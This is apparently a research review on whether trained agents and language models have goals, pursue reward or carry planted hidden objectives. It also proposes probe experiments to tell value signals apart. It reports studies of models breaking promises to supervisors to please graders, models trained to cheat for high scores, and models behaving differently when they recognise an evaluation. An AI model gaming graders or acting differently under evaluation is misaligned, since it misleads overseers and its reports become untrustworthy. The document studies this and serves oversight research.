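It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had a goal of going right. Langosco and colleagues offer a test that compares how well an agent's path fits maximising some reward with how well it fits a mechanism that has no aim. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for its target's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had only memorised a route and got stuck. They didn't calculate this probability for CoinRun, where an agent that just pushed right and jumped over obstacles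 would behave much like one that had going right as a goal.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for a goal inside another of Langosco's networks. The network had been trained to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, always guessing "cheese" predicted its choice correctly 71.4% of the time, while a formula based on three distances did so 82.4% of the time.

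About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, the active spot followed the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move where the routes divided changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels carried mostly, but not only, the cheese's position.

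A much smaller edit, raising one number out of 32,768, also often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. On a measure of how readily the network took the path to a chosen square, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the researchers had not found everything that led the network to the cheese.

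This is better evidence of a goal than most ablations provide, because each edit implied a particular destination and the network found its own route there. But the channels represent where the cheese is, with no sign that they represent how much it is worth. They might also be a late stage of vision, in which case the edit made the network "see" cheese in a new place, and how seeing cheese leads to approaching it is still unexplained.

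Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have since studied how such goals form by training 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, 96 of which then learned to reach a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and fitted a single score to each object. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, even though training had never required a choice between two rewarded objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and if the two training objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second object's new feature much less. An agent's final reward is therefore a poor guide to what it pursues unless we also know its earlier training.

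### Do coherent choices reveal goals?

Researchers have fitted similar scores to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They assumed that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around a mean μ with a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

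P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Linear probes could predict the utilities from hidden states. Mazeika and colleagues also described small chains of events to the models, and larger models' preferences for the early steps more closely matched the value of the likely outcomes. When the models answered open-ended questions, the largest gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models have value systems.

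Critics have doubted that such answers reflect a single utility, because models' choices can shift with the wording of a question, the order of the options and even their labels. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, controlled for all three and tested seven open models against the rule that if a model usually prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as reliably as either. All seven still broke this rule more often than chance would explain.

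The rule holds only if every item's utility has the same variance, and Mazeika's formula lets the variance differ. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 9, 0.125 and 0.125. The formula then gives B over C 98% of the time but A over C only 75% of the time, so a single utility can break the rule. But a single utility can't produce a full cycle as a stable pattern, whether or not the variances are equal. GPT-OSS 20B gave such a cycle when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

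Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. This assumption predicts its choices better, but the model needn't have several sets of values. It took about four rankings to account for DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about which isotope has the longer half-life, which is purely a question of fact.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about goals. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. If the utilities were goals, a model should have written better when the prize was an outcome it ranked highly.

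| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, against prize it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to try hard, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The judges were other language models that didn't see the prizes. Instructions to try hard improved the work, so the models had room to do better, and the results with harmful prizes show that they didn't simply ignore the sponsor. Perhaps they doubted that the more agreeable prizes were real, or a goal might affect which action a model takes without affecting how well it writes. Even so, a coherent set of preferences isn't enough to show that a model has a goal. Choices with consequences seem to be a better guide than stated preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*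 (2026), preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

None of these experiments had a known answer to check against. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one that did, by training a language model to have a hidden objective and then asking four teams to find it. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, have odd biases. One was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that training had never rewarded. That is good evidence of a goal, because separately trained habits would not have extended to the new cases.

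Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, data searches and unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. So an internal signal can help uncover a goal, at least when researchers combine it with other evidence.

Auditing may be harder with other models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, covering 14 kinds of planted behaviour that direct questions don't reveal. Models trained on invented documents, as Marks's partly was, were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Some tools that worked well by themselves gave little help to an AI agent carrying out the whole audit.

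### Does reward become what a model pursues?

Marks's team had deliberately trained a model to seek high scores. Alex Turner discusses whether ordinary reinforcement learning does the same in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that the training program uses reward to change a network, and that the network need not represent reward at all. If a robot trained with a method like PPO earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and those are probably about rubbish and bins.

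Training on reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward, because it equally favours agents that seek something that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in the room, for example, training also favours agents that seek red objects. In CoinRun, the agents learned to seek neither the reward nor the coin.

Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's goal, but it doesn't rule this out. A CoinRun agent sees only the screen and has no concept of a grader. A language model has already been trained on text about graders, scores and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

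Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking in copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, because a model simply told what the grader rewarded might recognise a test. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

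| Copy of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy mostly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when the preferences were reversed. The 9% is the more informative figure, because without the documents this copy broke its promise about 87% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it give up a task it would otherwise have finished. Results were similar for matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. As a check, the researchers applied the method to three models trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority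 in most tests, but often failed with the model trained to please users.

This is evidence against any confident claim that reinforcement learning doesn't make reward one of a model's aims. It doesn't quite show that a model would come to value the reward signal for its own sake, which is what Turner doubted. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might also please the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and their test can't distinguish the two motives.

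### What would show that a model seeks its reward

A model that represents its reward should contain a signal that tracks what the grader rewards, even when correctness stays the same. If the grader starts giving higher scores to code with single quotation marks, the signal should rise for that code, although the code works no better. A signal that doesn't change is more likely to reflect whether the code works.

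To show that the model seeks reward, we would need to see the same news change its behaviour at once, before new rewards could retrain it, including in tasks where it has to find a different route to a high score. We would also need to see it choose an unfinished task with a high score over a finished task with no score, whereas a model whose goal is only to finish tasks would choose the finished one.

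Researchers then have to connect the signal to the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5 that comes close to doing this. Probes showed that the model distinguished between training tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and that this distinction grew stronger as training went on. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned. This suggests that the model used its representation of the grader, but a model with a goal other than high reward could use one too.

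The remaining step is to remove the model's other reasons for seeking a high score. A model that seeks high scores only to avoid modification should stop once it believes that scores no longer affect its training. If it still gives up other things it wants in order to get a high score, reward itself is probably among its goals.

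## Which experiments would tell the rival explanations apart in a trained model?

Suppose a language model is halfway through an algebra problem. It has tentatively written that x is 12, and some signal in its hidden state is higher than it was when the model began. At least seven quantities could explain the rise:

- Value under the model's own policy. If 80% of the answers the model would write from this point are right, the value is 0.8.
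- Prediction error. If the latest step raised that chance from 0.7 to 0.8, the error is 0.1.
- Confidence in an answer. The chance that x really is 12 may be only 0.4, since the model can still check its work and correct it.
- Difficulty of the question. Perhaps 30% of students can solve this problem, and that figure stays the same however well the model is doing.
- Position in the text. The model is 400 tokens into its answer.
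- Expected approval by a grader. A grader that gives marks for neat working might award the finished answer 0.9.
- A quantity assembled only by the probe. The hidden state may contain the length of the question, its topic and the tone of the last sentence separately, and only the researchers' probe combines them into a forecast.

Expected approval equals value when the grader's score is the only reward. To separate the two, researchers need a task that rewards the model with something else, such as points in a game, while a grader marks the answers by its own standard. The table lists each explanation's predictions for six experiments. In the experiments where wrong answers earn points, the grader still gives marks for right ones.

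| Explanation | Splice in a better step | Pay for wrong answers | Make one outcome worthless | Cut the token budget | Same text, later checkpoint | Plant a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Rises and stays up | Reverses | Falls on the way to that outcome | Falls | Follows the model's new success rate | Rises when the reward becomes likely |
| Prediction error | One spike | One jump at the news | One dip at the news | One dip at the news | Shrinks where success is now expected | Spikes when the reward is a surprise |
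| Confidence in an answer | Changes only if there is an answer to judge | No change | No change | No change if the answer is already written | Changes if the model judges the answer better | No change |
| Difficulty | No change | No change | No change | No change | Same ranking of questions | No change |
| Position | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Expected approval | Rises and stays up | No change | No change unless marks depend on it | Falls | Moves towards what the training grader rewarded | Rises if the grader rewards it |
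| Made by the probe | Follows the wording | Varies with the probe | Varies with the probe | Varies with the probe | No steady link to success | Same as after training on random rewards |

Researchers have planted rewards, compared checkpoints and reversed a model's beliefs about its grader, but they have seldom recorded a claimed value signal while doing so. They have also run partial versions of the splice and budget tests. No published study seems to have made an outcome worthless and measured such a signal's response. The full designs below are therefore proposals, most adapted from the dopamine experiments.

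### Splicing in a better step

The splice test is the counterpart of moving a mouse instantly along its track. Researchers stop a model partway through an answer and have it finish many times from that point. Suppose 30% of the finished answers are right. They then insert a step that brings the solution closer, have the model finish many times from the new point, and find that 80% are right. The next few steps are routine and leave the chance of a right answer at 80%.

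| | Before the splice | Spliced step | Next step | Step after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Value signal | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error signal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Position signal (step number) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The position signal changes by the same amount as it would after a useless step of the same length. If the chance of solving the problem starts at 0.1 instead, the value signal still ends at 0.8, but the spike in the error signal grows to 0.7. A splice that lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.3 should produce a dip of 0.5 in the error signal. A correct step that leaves the chance unchanged should move a signal that merely marks good steps, but not an error signal.

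Researchers have to estimate the size of the jump from repeated attempts, and even with 100 attempts from each point, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.06. If they pick the splices with the largest estimated jumps, luck will have inflated some of those estimates, so they need fresh attempts to measure the jumps at the chosen splices.

A splice can give misleading results if the model detects it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a second model to write a plausible but wrong next step in the style of the previous steps. Even a good imitation may contain words that the first model would rarely produce, and a surprise signal would then spike at the splice whether or not the step helped. Taking the step from another of the first model's own attempts at the same problem reduces this risk. The paper also includes a method for rewording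 a chain of reasoning without changing its content. This is a good control because rewording should leave value almost unchanged.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, ran the experiment closest to this test. They wrote conversations in which a player changes paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each try. They ran these conversations through Qwen3-8B. In paragraphs written once the player knew the rule, they subtracted the average hidden state before the rule was met from the average after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis. Because the subtraction always compares later words with earlier ones, part of the direction could reflect position in the text.

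Their test on computer code avoids that problem. They gave the model 225 correct solutions to programming problems, as if it had written them, and damaged versions of the same solutions. The signal was higher on average for the correct versions, but the difference was largest when the researchers had shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) or replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69). Real bugs and syntax errors had less effect.

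Renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working, so a signal that falls more for ugly names than for real bugs seems to track how the code looks at least as much as its chance of success. But the model might also find unreadable code harder to check, which would make a lower estimate of success reasonable. Jiang and colleagues averaged the signal over the rest of the code and did not measure the chance of success by repeated attempts, so their result can't distinguish value from prediction error either.

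### Answers that go wrong by themselves

Some answers contain a natural version of the backward splice. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a wrong answer became unrecoverable. They restarted two Qwen3 models from many points in each answer, usually eight times per point. They called an answer unrecoverable once no more than 10% of the continuations from that point, and from each later point, were right.

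A probe trained to predict right answers did poorly at separating wrong answers that had become unrecoverable partway through from those that another attempt could have rescued. At the end of wrong answers from the larger model, it gave 81% of the unrecoverable ones at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of the recoverable ones. A value signal should be lower for the unrecoverable answers. Perhaps a model that has settled on a wrong answer sounds surer than one that is still wavering, in which case the probe would be measuring confidence.

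But Subhnil and colleagues got the opposite ranking from another probe on the same layers, which they trained on the success rates of continuations from wrong answers. In random pairs of one unrecoverable answer and one that could still succeed, the original probe scored the unrecoverable answer higher 76% of the time, and the new probe 40% of the time. A perfect measure of value would almost never score it higher. The training also differed in other ways, so the labels alone may not explain the reversal. Either way, the ranking depended partly on the probe, so a single probe's ranking is weak evidence about what the model itself computes.

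Answers tended to become unrecoverable late, so a rule that used only the answer's length could guess fairly well at which step this happened. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find that step did no better than this rule in any of ten runs. The original probe's score did drop at that step. In the larger model, it dropped more there than at other steps in similar positions, so position alone can't explain the drop. The researchers detected no such difference in the smaller model, which had about a tenth as many answers to compare.

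These natural failures are a hard test for an error signal because, in most of them, the chance of success was already low just before the answer became unrecoverable, so even a perfect signal would have shown only a small dip. Researchers who insert steps themselves can choose ones that change the chance of success enough to produce a detectable signal.

### Paying for wrong answers

A step towards the right answer usually raises both value and the apparent correctness of the work. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the answer fixed and changing the reward. They show the model a finished answer that has a 90% chance of being right, then tell it that only wrong answers earn the point in this round. The value falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so an error signal should dip once, by 0.8, while confidence in the answer should stay at 0.9.

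The model must finish its answer before the announcement. Otherwise it could write a wrong answer, and value would rise towards 1. Answers that are probably wrong make a good comparison because their value should rise from 0.1 to 0.9. If the signal falls for both kinds of answer, the model may only be reacting to an odd instruction.

No published study seems to have recorded a claimed value signal during such a reversal, but Højmark and colleagues reversed what copies of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader and measured the copies' behaviour. Changing one belief in one copy would have given an ambiguous result. A model that reads documents saying its grader rewards a coding style may adopt the style to please the grader, because it assumes that users like it too, or because the documents brought the style to mind.

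Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, therefore define a "grader gap" between two copies with opposite beliefs:

grader gap = rate of the behaviour if the grader rewards it − rate if the grader rewards the opposite

For broken promises, the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over o3's training.

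Researchers could use the same pair of copies to find out what an internal signal follows. Suppose each copy processes two programs that work equally well and differ only in their quotation marks, and the signal takes these values:

| | Program with single quotes | Program with double quotes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that believes the grader rewards single quotes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
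| Copy that believes the grader rewards double quotes | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

A signal that tracks whether the code works should give the same difference in both copies. Here the difference changes by 0.6 between the copies, as expected if the signal tracks the grader's approval. Comparing differences also cancels any overall shift that the extra training caused in one copy's hidden states.

Højmark and colleagues describe two problems that can arise when researchers state the grader's preference in the prompt. One model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Another, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. Both would look indifferent to the grader, although the first was aiming for a reward. Training the model to believe that the grader has a given preference makes these problems less likely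 but can't rule them out.

Jiang and colleagues found tentative evidence that a value-like signal can respond to evaluation itself. They studied a Llama-based model that other researchers had trained to add type hints, a kind of label in code, whenever it recognised an evaluation. Before that training, the signal was about the same for ordinary prompts and prompts that implied an evaluation. Afterwards, it was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for the evaluation prompts. The model may have linked evaluation with reward, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the evaluation tasks also had a clearer standard of success.

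### Making one outcome worthless

In a version of the devaluation test for language models, the left path leads to a gold coin 90% of the time and the right path leads to a silver coin 60% of the time. Each coin is worth one point. After playing for a while, the model gets a message that gold coins are now worth nothing, and it has to choose a path without seeing any further results.

| | Value before the message | Value after | Chance of getting the coin |
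|---|---|---|---|
| Left path (gold) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right path (silver) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A value signal that takes account of the news should fall on the left path and stay the same on the right. A signal for the chance of getting a coin should stay the same on both paths. A running average of the points each path has earned should also stay the same, because no new points have arrived. If the model switches to the right path while the signal on the left stays at 0.9, its choice must depend on something other than that signal.

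The silver coin is a control. Bad news might lower any signal related to mood or tone, but it should do so for both paths. A model could also avoid gold because the words "gold" and "nothing" now appear together, without computing the value of each path. To check for this, researchers can use an equally negative message that doesn't change the points, such as "the gold coins are dirty."

A message in the prompt tests only values that the model worked out from the prompt. Testing an outcome that became attractive during training requires a different method, such as further training on documents that describe the outcome as no longer rewarded. The emoji maze would suit this well because its reward is arbitrary. Researchers could teach the trained model, outside the maze, that the rewarded emoji now loses points, then check whether the "reward" direction and the model's moves change on its first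 trial back in the maze.

### Cutting the token budget

Suppose a model solves a problem 80% of the time when it may write 8,000 tokens and 10% of the time when it may write 500. Telling it that only 500 tokens remain lowers value by 0.7. The question and the model's place in the text stay the same, and so does the chance that any provisional answer it has already written is right.

Researchers have to announce the limit to the model, because the hidden state depends on the text the model has processed. A limit missing from that text can make the model fail but can't change the signal beforehand. Researchers must also enforce the limit when they measure the new success rate, and check that the model adapts to it. A model that writes until it is cut off, despite the announcement, may have a good estimate of success that doesn't account for the limit.

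The wording of the announcement could itself cause a change. As a control, researchers can reduce the limit from 8,000 tokens to 6,000 on a problem that takes 2,000. The announcement is worded almost the same way, but this reduction doesn't affect the chance of success.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed how much a model reasoned. The model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. They tried to predict whether it would solve each mathematics problem, using its hidden state just before it began to write. A problem counted as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

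| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe (AUC) | Nonlinear probe (AUC) | Question length (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

The linear probe became less accurate as the model's performance improved. This isn't strong evidence against the value explanation, because the more a model reasons, the more its success depends on steps it hasn't yet taken. The experiment also doesn't meet the requirements of the budget test, since Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each setting. To test for value, they would have to fit one probe, keep it fixed, and check whether its estimates rise on the questions that extra reasoning makes solvable.

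Their experiment is more informative about difficulty. They used about 4,000 competition problems, with data on how hard students found each one and how often the model solved it. Probes predicted difficulty for students with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's success rate with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. Yet probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' ratings did. So the hidden states contain information about the model's chances of success beyond how hard people find the problem. Before the model has written anything, though, high difficulty for that model means the same as low value, so separating the two requires a splice or a budget cut.

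### Comparing checkpoints

Researchers can run the same text through checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved throughout training, and measure each checkpoint's success rate from the same points in the text. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves another at 0.9. A value signal should rise by 0.6 on the first problem and stay the same on the second. A signal for how hard people find the problems should rank them as before. An error signal should shrink wherever the model has learned to predict success. If a helpful step once raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8 and now raises it only from 0.75 to 0.8, the error signal at that step should fall from 0.5 to 0.05.

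Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted probes to checkpoints from a small mathematics model's GRPO training. As the model improved, the probe for difficulty to people became more accurate and the probe for difficulty to language models became less accurate. These results don't establish that reinforcement learning favours difficulty over value, partly because the two probes used labels for different problems. The labels for difficulty to language models also came from other models' scores and stayed fixed while this model learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether any signal tracked the model's own changing chances of solving a problem.

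Comparing a base model with its finished version can suggest which signals training has changed. Jiang and colleagues measured their value axis on 55,000 prompts people had sent to chatbots. In the finished model, readings were highest for requests to extract facts in a fixed format and lowest for open-ended questions and politically sensitive ones, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The base model largely lacked these patterns. Jiang and colleagues interpret them as differences in confidence, but expected approval could also explain them if training taught the model that graders often dislike political answers.

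A probe fitted to an early checkpoint may fail on a later one only because the hidden states have shifted, and a probe refitted at each checkpoint may succeed by finding new shortcuts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may need refitting when the model's policy changes substantially. Researchers should report results for both the fixed and the refitted probes. They can also train another copy of the model for just as long with randomly assigned rewards, to measure how much the signal changes when there is nothing to learn about reward.

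### Models in which the reward is known

All these tests would be more convincing if researchers first tried them on a model for which they already knew the right answer, much as model recovery checks a fitting procedure on artificial data. They could use a model trained with PPO and a critic that shares its layers. If a method can't recover the critic's estimates there, its failure to find value elsewhere is weak evidence that value is absent. Recovering the estimates would not show that the model uses them to choose words, because a critic on shared layers is itself a kind of probe. Xu and colleagues included a PPO-trained model, but they compared its value neurons with those of related models, not with its critic.

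Researchers could also plant a reward during training. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* used a maze of emoji and found that the direction for punished moves made the model more likely to write words about failure and impossibility. The emoji were neutral, so the link came from the punishment. To test for value specifically, researchers could make one emoji worth twice as much as another and check whether the signal doubles.

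To plant preferences for words, Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of a model to pick a particular word, such as "dolphin", from lists of four or five. Before training, the value axis was highest on that word in 21% of trials, about the rate expected by chance. After training, it was highest on that word in 36.2%. Training on choices therefore raised the signal without training it directly.

The signal rose only when the word appeared in the model's own answer, not when it appeared in the user's list of options. Boosting the signal on a listed option also didn't make the model choose that option more often. A value signal that guides choice should respond to the listed options and affect which one the model chooses. This signal therefore seems closer to an estimate of the model's own progress, which is also how Jiang and colleagues interpret it.

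Højmark's group tested its behavioural method on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for high scores. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap for one coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned the cheating less fully.

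Outside researchers can now use a planted objective for internal tests as well. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of Anthropic's model with a hidden objective. That model had learned that graders favour chocolate in recipes, so researchers could add chocolate to a fish soup, which makes the dish worse, and see how a signal changes. A signal for quality should fall, and one for expected approval should rise. But a narrow planted objective may leave a much clearer trace than anything a model learns in ordinary training, so a method that finds it could still miss a natural one.

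### What researchers can do with a model but not with a brain

Researchers can return a frozen model to exactly the same state and change one thing. They can't do this with a rat, because it remembers earlier tests, so the same event won't surprise it in the same way twice.

Researchers can even move a state from one run into another. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) took the hidden state at one token of a worked answer to an arithmetic problem and inserted it into a run where the same model had to solve the same problem without showing its steps. The model then often gave the right answer, even when the worked answer had been wrong. A state from a failed attempt can therefore still lead to a correct answer, which is a good reason to measure a state's value by continuing from it instead of by how the original attempt ended.

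Full access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a clear result. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.95, against 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The researchers then replaced hidden states in wrong answers with hidden states from right ones. The output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that the signal reflects errors without causing them. But the replacement also changed everything else those hidden states contained, so the incoherent output doesn't show what the error signal does.

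Retraining is probably the greatest advantage of studying models instead of animals. Researchers can train copies of one model on the same data with opposite rewards, which with mice would require raising the same mouse twice. But the copies are all versions of a single model, and even 500 answers from one language model are evidence about only one network, whereas an experiment on 15 mice covers 15 brains. To learn what reinforcement learning usually produces, researchers would have to repeat the training from different random starting points and on different models.

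### Where the comparison with brains fails

Researchers can identify dopamine neurons by their genes and trace where they release dopamine, whatever signal the neurons turn out to carry. They have no such independent way to identify a "dopamine neuron" in a language model, because they select it for resembling a prediction error.

The two systems also differ in what counts as reward. A thirsty mouse wants water before any experiment begins, and researchers can make the water less valuable by letting the mouse drink. A language model has no known equivalent of thirst. Its reward could be the score used to train it, the points mentioned in the prompt or the user's approval, and a signal may track one of these but not the others. The signal may also have nothing to do with the model's own expected reward. In Demircan and colleagues' grid task, Llama carried signals that matched the values of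 another agent whose moves it was predicting.

Varying the delay before a reward is less useful for telling signals apart in a model than in an animal. Animals discount rewards that are seconds away, which gives value a characteristic shape over time, but a language model need not prefer a short answer to a long one. Xu and colleagues trained their probe with a discount factor of 0.99999 per token, so a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 99% of its value. At that rate, value is almost identical to the probability of success, and tests that vary the delay can't separate the two.

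A researcher who teleports a mouse along a track can assume that it responds to its new place, because a mouse doesn't know what an experiment is. After the same kind of change, a language model might respond to its new place, to the oddness of the change, or to a suspicion that it is being tested, so researchers need a control for each. A late checkpoint of o3, for example, sometimes reasoned openly about what its grader would reward.
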